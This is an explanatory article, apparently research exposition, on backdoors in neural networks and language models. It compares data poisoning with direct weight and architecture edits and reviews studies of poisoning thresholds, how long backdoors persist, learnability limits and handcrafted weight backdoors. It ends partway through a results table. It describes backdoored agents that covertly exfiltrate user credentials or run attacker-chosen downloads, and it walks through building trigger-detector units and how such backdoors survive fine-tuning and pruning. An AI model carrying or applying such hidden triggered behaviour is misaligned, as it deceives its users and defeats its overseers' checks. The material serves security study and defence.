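# Backdoors built with full access to a model's weights, and how they differ from data poisoning

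## What a backdoor is and what access an attacker can have

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a condition chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs the model behaves as users expect, so ordinary testing seldom finds the backdoor. The condition is called the trigger, and it can be a phrase, a pattern of pixels, a topic or a person's face. The hidden behaviour is called the payload. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

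*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces backdoor research to 2017, when Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small patch to some of its training pictures and giving those pictures a false label. Adding or altering training examples in this way is called data poisoning. It is still the most common assumption about what an attacker can do in the research surveyed by *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Some attackers have full access to the model's design and weights, and can build a backdoor without poisoning any data.

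### A black square that means zero

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of a model that reads handwritten digits. The trigger is a black square in the bottom right corner of the image, and the payload is the answer "0". The model reads a seven correctly unless the square is added to the image, in which case it answers "0".

Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model gets 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary images right, its clean accuracy is 99%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the attacker stamps the square on 1,000 images of digits other than zero and the model answers "0" to 970 of them, the attack success rate is 97%. The count excludes images of real zeros because a model without the backdoor would answer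 "0" to them too.

The attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high. A buyer can measure only clean accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the buyer does not have. If a model of the same design without a backdoor also scores about 99%, the test gives the buyer no reason to suspect one.

A trigger can be an everyday object or a broad pattern in text. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition systems that responded to sunglasses and earrings. For language models, Li, Liu and colleagues list long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a kind of conditional pattern rather than a single string. The choice of trigger matters in practice because an attacker has to get a black square into the input, whereas ordinary users will supply the trigger themselves if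 it is a topic.

### Weights, layers, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers used in that computation. Each layer contains many units. In a simple case, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This output is the unit's activation.

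With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5, so the activation is 0.5. If the second weight is −1 instead, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Activations vary with the input even though the weights stay the same. This makes a backdoor possible, because the weights can include a unit that stays at zero on almost every input and becomes active when the trigger appears.

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each computes and how they connect. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a task. It can change all the weights, or it can produce an adapter, a small set of added weights that people share as a separate file. In a weight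 edit, somebody computes which weights to change and writes in the new values directly, without training on examples, as with the step from −0.5 to −1 above.

### The routes into a model

An attacker's intention can enter at several points, which differ mainly in how close to the model the attacker has to get.

Poisoning training data requires the least access. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Developers also collect instructions and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit bad ones. Poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough to create a backdoor.

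The training code feeds in the examples and updates the weights. An attacker who alters it can insert a backdoor without changing the dataset. The code usually draws on third-party libraries, many of them open source, so the attacker doesn't have to work for the developer. A more likely attacker is the firm that does the training. Li and colleagues observe in their 2020 survey that a customer may give a cloud platform clean data and a sound training schedule, and the platform can still replace both during the run.

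An attacker can also tamper more subtly, through the random numbers used in training. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not depend on a few of them. In the Dropout Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker manipulates that selection to lower the model's performance on chosen classes of input. This is cruder than the black square because it damages whole classes instead of installing a particular answer, but every training example can be genuine. Such tampering is hard to check for because training runs also differ without it.

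An attacker with weight access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's parameters, needs none of this. They can edit a few weights, train the model further on any data, or attach an adapter, and then pass the result on.

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model's architecture, for instance by adding a module that responds to the trigger. Sources disagree somewhat about who could do this. Vassilev and colleagues think the attack is possible when a customer outsources training to a cloud service. Li and colleagues assume in their 2020 survey that a cloud platform cannot change the architecture, because the customer supplied it and would notice. Presumably it depends on whether the customer compares the returned model's architecture with the original.

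A language model's weights typically come with a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes) and sometimes code for loading the model. An attacker who changes one of these files can also alter the model's behavior, without changing any weights. The NIST taxonomy mentions this route only as malicious code in components from suppliers, and it leaves attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity.

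The table sets these routes against four people who might plausibly use them.

| Route | Stranger on the web | Contractor who trains the model | Someone who re-uploads an open model | Insider at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Yes, through pages that developers collect | Yes | Yes, by training the copy further | Yes |
| Training code and randomness | Only through a shared library | Yes | Only in their own further training | Yes |
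| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes, if the customer does not check | Yes, if users run the altered design | Yes |
| Files shipped with the model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everyone in the table who has access to the weights can also poison training data, and the two methods overlap. Vassilev and colleagues give an attack called TrojNN as an example of tampering with a model directly, yet it works partly through data: the attacker computes a trigger that suits an already trained network, then retrains the network on examples that contain it. Li and colleagues point out in their 2020 survey that attacks designed for someone who controls only the dataset remain available to someone who controls the model. An attacker with weight access can therefore achieve at least as much as one who can only poison data. However, the re-uploader starts from a finished model and can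 rarely afford to repeat its original training, and so has to poison at the fine-tuning stage.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

Papers on backdoors often call a setting "white-box", but they mean different things by it. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for what the attacker knows and list what the attacker can change separately, so their white-box attacker may know every weight but be unable to change any. The 2020 survey applies the word to an attacker who knows the training data. In the survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues mean an attacker who can read and modify the weights. *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), applies it to both attacker and defender when each has full access to the architecture, the weights, the training process and the data.

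Weight access concerns what the attacker can change, while weight inspection is the defender's ability to read the parameters of a delivered model. Either can exist without the other. If a dishonest engineer tampers with a model that customers reach only over the internet, the attacker has weight access but the customers cannot inspect the weights. If a developer unknowingly trains on a poisoned web page, the attacker has no weight access, and the developer can read all the weights and also search the training data. With a tampered open model, the attacker has weight access and the defender can inspect the weights.

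Defenders tend to have fewer options as the attacker's access grows. In the 2020 survey's scheme, a defender who took only a dataset from outside can clean the data and still controls everything else. A defender who took a finished model controls what happens to inputs before they reach it, but can examine or modify the model itself only if the supplier hands over the weights. Inspecting the weights may then be the main resource left, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit what somebody has encoded in a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software.

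### Where the NIST taxonomy places these attacks

The March 2025 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST lists as final, treats data poisoning and model poisoning as two kinds of poisoning attack, its class for attacks at the training stage. In data poisoning the attacker controls part of the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the model and its parameters. For predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), the taxonomy lists backdoor poisoning separately as an attack on a system's integrity, and lists model poisoning under integrity, availability and the supply chain. For generative AI, it discusses both data poisoning and model poisoning as supply-chain attacks, and its index lists model poisoning only under that heading.

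In this taxonomy, "model poisoning" covers much more than editing weights, and its boundaries are inconsistent. The main text describes it as directly modifying the trained model, while the glossary describes it as modifying the training process. The taxonomy classes the Dropout Attack as model poisoning but puts backdoors in the architecture under backdoor poisoning. Most of the model poisoning attacks it lists concern federated learning, in which many devices jointly train one model and a dishonest participant sends in bad updates. Such a participant can push the weights in some direction but cannot set them directly, and so has less control than an attacker with weight access.

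### How open models reach their users

The re-uploader matters because people now download models from public websites. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the leading site for this is Hugging Face. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. The number of public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026).

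Many of these models were built from other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses "family trees" to trace these relationships across 1.86 million models.

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives by the summer of 2026, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. The third-largest source of derivatives in that report, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes other developers' models in ready-to-use form.

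Much of this repackaging is quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. The original developer seldom does it. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Qwen itself had published only 54 of 28,531 conversions of its models to GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a language model looked harmless at full precision and became harmful once quantized, so checking the original file does not establish how the converted one will behave.

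These counts overstate how many users an unknown re-uploader can reach. Just 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so an altered copy under an obscure name may attract almost no users. Still, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads are of models two or more derivations away from an original. Someone had access to the weights at each derivation, and few users can check what that person did because they can't yet count on files being signed.

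Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that long supply chains of this kind make it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish who is accountable. A company that serves its model over the internet can quickly replace a bad version, but no one can reliably recall a published file, because copies stay in use wherever people have saved them.

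## What poisoned training data can and cannot install

An attacker who poisons data doesn't have to work out which weights to change. The attacker supplies examples that pair a trigger with a payload, and training finds weights that fit both those examples and the rest of the dataset. This takes very little access, but the attacker can install only what a model can learn from examples, and somebody else usually controls the training run.

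### From digits to traffic signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts with an attack that would be easy if the attacker could redesign the model. The attacker would add a second network to detect only the trigger and override the first network's output whenever the trigger was present. But the customer has fixed the architecture, so a single set of weights has to both perform the original task and respond to the trigger. Poisoning the training data is one way to find such weights.

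BadNets poisoned the training data of a model that reads handwritten digits. It copied randomly chosen training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark, gave the copies a false label, and retrained the network. It tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 combinations of true digit and false answer. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%, and the network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Poisoning a larger share of the images made the backdoor more reliable but also caused more errors on ordinary images. A share of 10% was enough for the attack to work.

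BadNets then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs so that it would misclassify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. This worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% without poisoning and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it, depending on the sticker. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, taken near the researchers' office.

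Further training weakened the backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model that started from a US detector without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still lowered accuracy, but far less than before the retraining, when a backdoor meant to cause random errors had cut accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%.

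To strengthen the backdoor, *BadNets* identified the units that responded to the trigger and multiplied their incoming weights by 20 before retraining the network on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, and clean accuracy fell to 68.3%. An attacker who can only poison data could not have edited the weights this way. Some of the digit experiments also required changes to the training settings before the network would learn the backdoor. The attacker in *BadNets* runs the training and may even set the weights by hand.

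### What the poisoner leaves to other people

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers that people have ranked, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers or actions. Outsiders can most easily tamper with the pre-training data, and they have no control over later training.

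*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can add documents to the pre-training data, up to a set budget, but does not know the model's architecture or tokenizer and cannot control post-training or when the documents appear in training. The attacker also doesn't know the chat format the finished assistant will use, so the researchers wrote their poisoned documents in the chat formats of five other models and hoped that the backdoor would carry over.

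Getting poisoned documents into the dataset is difficult because developers filter and sample what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the dataset has to plant about 190,000. Allowing for worse odds, they give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

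The poisoner also cannot test the backdoor while there is still time to change it. Anyone can try the trigger once the finished model is public, but if the backdoor doesn't work, the attacker has to wait for the developer's next model. Results can vary widely between training runs, even with the same amount of poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model four times with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, changing only the random seed. The four runs ended with almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The attacker in that study trains the model before publishing it and can discard the weak versions, whereas a poisoner has to accept whichever version the developer trains.

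### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers long assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data to poison a model. That would make large models fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned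 documents randomly through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. For the smallest, the share was more than twenty times as large, at 0.0035%. The team tentatively suggests that the same number works at every size because larger models see more clean data but also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

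They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the attack success rate above 80% at every dataset size they tried. According to a formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five, although they caution that other formulas might fit as well.

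The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. In the language-switching experiment, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The poisoner doesn't choose the learning rate, so they can't know in advance how many examples they will need.

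In its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes, and considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Gibberish is an easy payload because the model only has to stop producing sensible text. Anthropic also doubts that the finding helps attackers much. It argues that their main obstacle was always getting any document into the dataset, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer.

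### More demanding payloads

The payload in *SilentCall* is more complicated. The model is an agent that can run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger is present, it carries out the user's request, adds a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and doesn't mention this in its reply. Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 fine-tuning runs with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The model never learned the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and learned it regularly only with about 1,000 or more. The share of examples that were poisoned did not predict success here either.

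When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often learned to send the credentials on ordinary requests too. Of the 36 successful backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned than clean examples misfired that rarely. An attacker who controls the whole dataset can include enough clean examples to limit these misfires. In pre-training, the problem hardly arises because poisoned examples are such a small part of the data.

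The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that a complex payload needs three or four times as much poison as gibberish. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) includes a very simple backdoor on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed sentence. It began to work only between 640 and 832 examples. Both of these studies trained adapters instead of the full set of weights, which may account for part of the higher threshold.

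In the most ambitious test so far, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, October 2026) pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. The payload was a fixed command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The triggers included an ordinary kind of text that turns up in users' own requests and a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

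The 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command for 92.7% of the test requests with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare string. These figures are higher than a normal attack success rate would be, because the team gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. Without a trigger, the agent almost never produced it. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the smallest model produced the command for 13.1% of requests and the middle one for 51.9%.

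The format of the poison made a large difference. Earlier studies mostly used imitation conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload. In this experiment, such conversations achieved only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger. The 92.7% came from documents such as manuals and change logs that described the rule in prose, as if it were a fact about how the system works. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model absorbs such a rule as knowledge, and that later training on clean conversations does little to correct it.

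All of this took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the team used only 2,500, with the rare string as the trigger on the largest model, the payload appeared for 1.4% of requests in a single training run. This result was far weaker than the one for gibberish, even though it used ten times as many documents as gibberish required. The team tested only a fixed command, so their results leave open whether poisoning can install a payload that adapts to its surroundings.

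### Whether later training removes the backdoor

A poisoner's backdoor has to survive post-training, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then applied both fine-tuning on conversations and training on ranked answers. Of the four kinds of poisoning they tried, one made the model produce gibberish, and after post-training it still did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Even 0.001% poison was enough for this backdoor to persist. Another made the model repeat its confidential instructions, and in all but the smallest models it extracted more than a hand-written attack on a clean model did. A third biased the model's answers to particular questions, such as which of two products is better. This bias also survived post-training, though it had no trigger and so was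 not a backdoor.

The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. It failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because post-training removed it. Complying requires a coherent answer to a harmful question, and poisoning 0.1% of the training data apparently did not teach them to give one. When the trigger was present, they tended to produce broken text.

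The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues installed was less persistent, and further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened it. They then imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure cut it almost to zero on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. This is encouraging for defenders, but the examples directly targeted the payload. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might weaken a backdoor that makes it comply with them, though there is less reason to expect the same training to remove a payload the developer has not thought of. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clean training on ranked answers and reinforcement learning hardly changed the attack success rate.

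Post-training can even make a backdoor more effective. Immediately after pre-training, Hu and colleagues' models seldom produced the command because they had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. Fine-tuning on clean conversations taught them the format, and the backdoor started to work. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model would have mostly missed the backdoor, even if they knew the trigger.

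### Kaneko's argument

The triggers so far have all been easy to describe. A more sophisticated attacker might want a trigger rule that works like a digital signature. The attacker could make new triggers at will, but nobody else could work out the rule, however many triggers they had seen. Blocking known triggers wouldn't stop the attacker, who could always make another.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot install a rule of this kind if the model gets information about the rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples. Each label records whether its example comes with the payload or with a normal response.

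The trigger rule V is a function with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it is not. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each one according to V, and feeds the labelled examples to a training procedure. V affects the procedure only through these examples, so the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers would be the same for any other rule. If the attack succeeds, the trained model produces the payload on most triggers and on few other inputs.

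That model can now serve as a test for triggers. Let h(x) = 1 if the model produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model fails to produce the payload on 6% of triggers and produces it on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers. Then h disagrees with V on 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 2% = 4% of inputs. The disagreement can't exceed the larger of the two error rates, whatever the proportion of triggers.

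The training procedure has therefore taken labelled examples of V and returned a close approximation of V that also works on new inputs, which makes it, by definition, a learning algorithm for V. So if no feasible algorithm can learn V from examples, no feasible poisoning attack can install it. If an attack does install V, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure on them and get an equally good approximation.

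Giving the model a secret key does not get around this. If the key is in the input, such as in the system prompt, a defender who can see the full input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

### The test on four models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Each rule multiplies every number in the list by a separate secret weight, adds up the results and divides the sum by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

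In the learnable version, all but one of the secret weights are zero. The rule is then whether the number in one secret position is 512 or more, and a learner can find it by checking the positions in turn. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random.

A smaller case shows why the second version is so much harder. Suppose each input is a list of three numbers from 0 to 9, and the secret weights are 3, 7 and 4. A list is a trigger if its weighted sum leaves a remainder of at least 5 when divided by 10. The list 2, 5, 1 is a trigger because 6 + 35 + 4 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 5. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 52, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the new list is not a trigger. A nearly correct guess at the weights does hardly better than a wild one, so training, which works by small improvements, has no gradual path to the right weights.

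The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed response to lists that were triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labelled examples, to answer yes or no when asked if a list was a trigger. Half of all lists are triggers, so guessing scores 0.5. The attacker's score is the average of two rates: how often the model gave the response to triggers, and how often it correctly did not give it to other lists. For Qwen2.5-7B with the learnable rule, these were 0.87 and 0.95, which gives 0.91. The table shows the scores on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers.

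| Model | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the learnable rule, both sides improved as the number of triggers grew. On Qwen2.5-7B they scored near chance with 10 triggers, 0.58 and 0.57 with 100, and 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. With the hard rule, both sides stayed at chance. But the attacker's models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

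The weights were secret in both versions, so secrecy alone does not make a rule hard to reconstruct. Kaneko notes that with only 16 numbers, the hard version is hard for the kind of training that neural networks use, and that cryptographic hardness would need much longer lists. The experiment therefore doesn't show that no method could learn the hard version, but it is still the relevant test for an attacker who relies on ordinary fine-tuning.

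Another experiment used more realistic triggers, in which between one and ten particular strings must all appear in the text. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%, testing sizes roughly three times apart. The two needed the same number or differed by one size. Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker averaged 0.86 and the defender 0.84 when the trigger was a sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 when it was a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

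### What the argument takes for granted

The defender in Kaneko's proof already has a representative set of triggers, but a buyer who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko suggests that examples may come from deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or from investigating an attack afterward, but concedes that an attacker can make them hard to get by using rare or obscure triggers. The theorem offers little practical help against a backdoor that responds to one person's name and that the attacker uses only once.

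A defender who has the model and knows the payload can label any input by running it and checking whether the payload appears. The difficulty is finding inputs worth running. In the experiment with required strings, Kaneko also tested a defender who starts with no triggers and looks for them by trigger inversion, searching for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. With one or two required strings, this defender did as well as one with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, it usually failed to reach the target with 10,000 examples.

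The theorem also applies only to reconstructing the rule. It may still be possible to detect that a model has a backdoor, or to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, when reconstruction is impossible.

The proof also requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work, so it doesn't cover an attacker who designs inputs to reveal the rule. In the small example above, lists such as 4, 0, 0 and 7, 0, 0 depend on only one secret weight, so a learner could work out the weights one at a time. A defender who collected triggers from actual use would see ordinary lists, which don't isolate the weights. The attacker's examples would be more informative than the defender's, and the claim that an equal number of examples is enough would fail. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such inputs to make a rule cryptographically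 hard.

Hu and colleagues' prose documents seem to raise the same issue, because they state the rule outright instead of giving labelled examples of it, and a document could in principle state a secret key. The triggers they used were simple patterns that a defender could learn from examples anyway, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn a complicated rule from a description and then apply it, which an attacker would need to exploit the gap.

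### Why writing to the weights is different

An attacker with weight access does not need the model to learn the rule. In the small example, an attacker who knows the secret weights 3, 7 and 4 could write them directly into a unit that computes the weighted sum, and set other units to compute the remainder and compare it with 5. The difficulty of learning the rule from examples then no longer matters. The proof fails at its first step, because no training procedure produced the rule from labelled examples, so the defender has none to rerun.

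The defender can still read the weights, and in a case this small would probably find the three numbers. Writing a rule in by hand isn't enough to hide it from someone who can read every weight, and the known ways of hiding one rely on cryptography. Kaneko lists several such backdoors. In each, the attacker sets the weights, controls the randomness of training or freely chooses the function that the model computes.

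Whether the theorem covers a backdoor depends on how the rule got into the model, not on how much access the attacker had. Kaneko explicitly allows the attacker to run the training. Someone who downloads an open model, fine-tunes it in the standard way on poisoned examples and uploads it again has had full access to the weights, but the theorem still covers the backdoor if the rule entered only through the labels. The theorem does not cover the step in *BadNets* where Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights of the trigger units, because they chose those units for their response to the trigger. Their trigger was a sticker, though, and a defender with enough pictures of it could have learned to recognise it. Direct access to the weights lets an attacker install rules that poisoning cannot, but it does not stop a defender from learning to recognise a simple trigger.

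## Building a backdoor by hand in the weights or the architecture

A trained network usually contains units that contribute little to its answers. An attacker with weight access can find them by switching units off one at a time and checking whether accuracy falls. If accuracy doesn't fall, the attacker can reuse the unit with little effect on the model's ordinary performance. The attacker sets the unit's incoming weights so that it becomes active only when the trigger is present, and its outgoing weight so that this activation raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

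### A trigger detector in one unit

Suppose an image has four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the trigger is white, black, white, black, or (1, 0, 1, 0). The attacker gives the unit the incoming weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. A bright pixel then raises the sum where the trigger is white and lowers it where the trigger is black. Most units also add a fixed number, the bias, to the sum. Here the bias is −1.5, so the unit is active only when the weighted sum exceeds 1.5. Otherwise it outputs zero, under the rule described earlier, which is usually called ReLU.

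For the trigger, the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the bias lowers it to 0.5. A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. If the outgoing weight to the target answer is 20, the trigger adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to that answer's score. An ordinary image such as (0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.2) is fairly similar to the trigger, but its sum is only 1.2. The bias lowers this to −0.3, so the unit outputs zero and the target score does not change.

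If the network would normally give "7" a score of 9 and "0" a score of 2, the trigger raises the score for "0" to 12, and the answer changes from "7" to "0". The bias has to work for both ordinary and triggered images. With a bias of −1, the ordinary image would add 4 to the target score and might cause a visible mistake. With a bias of −1.9, a slightly blurred trigger such as (0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05), whose sum is 1.8, would no longer work.

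Single units can also compute the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, a unit with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1.5 is active only if both inputs are 1. With a bias of −0.5, it is active if at least one input is 1. A unit with one input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Any rule about such inputs can be built from these three operations, so an attacker with enough spare units could write in a very complicated trigger.

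### Handcrafted backdoors in real networks

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) were the first to build backdoors by hand in ordinary trained networks. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2022, they argue that earlier research treated poisoning as part of the definition of a backdoor, when it is only one way to change the weights. Their attacker could be a contractor, an insider or someone who re-uploads the model.

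A real network is harder to alter than the four-pixel example because the trigger's signal has to pass through many layers, and the altered units also affect ordinary answers. Hong and colleagues worked through the network layer by layer. The early layers of an image model contain filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. A filter responds most strongly where the image matches its pattern, so the researchers wrote the trigger's pattern into a few filters. For the later layers, they ran a small set of images through the network with and without the trigger, picked the units whose activations differed most, and changed the weights to widen the difference. Finally, they connected those units to the target answer. For deeper networks, they also adjusted the trigger to suit the existing weights.

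They tested the method on four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and cars), and faces of public figures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every backdoored model they reported, and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. Altering the smaller networks took a few minutes, and altering the face recognition model took about an hour.

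The attacker needs little data. On CIFAR-10, the handcrafted attack reached 100% success with 50 sample images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. The attacker uses the 50 images only to measure activations, so they don't have to come from the original training set.

### Whether fine-tuning and pruning remove them

A detector unit edited into the weights can survive fine-tuning unchanged, because training changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the error. In the four-pixel example, the ordinary image gives −0.3 before ReLU. A slightly different weight would still give a negative number, so the unit would still output zero. As long as all the buyer's images leave the unit at zero, training does not adjust its incoming weights.

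Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their models for five passes over clean data for the same task. The success rate of the handcrafted backdoors fell by up to about 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for backdoors made by data poisoning.

They also tried fine-pruning, which removes filters that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the remaining network. The four-pixel detector would be easy for this defence to remove, since it is inactive on ordinary inputs. On house numbers, with pruning that lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, the handcrafted backdoors succeeded more often than the poisoned ones, at 96% against 69% for one trigger and 89% against 80% for another. But on CIFAR-10 they succeeded less often with all four triggers. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence. Before any defence, they were all between 96% and 100%.

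| Trigger | Fine-tuning: poisoned | Fine-tuning: handcrafted | Fine-pruning: poisoned | Fine-pruning: handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
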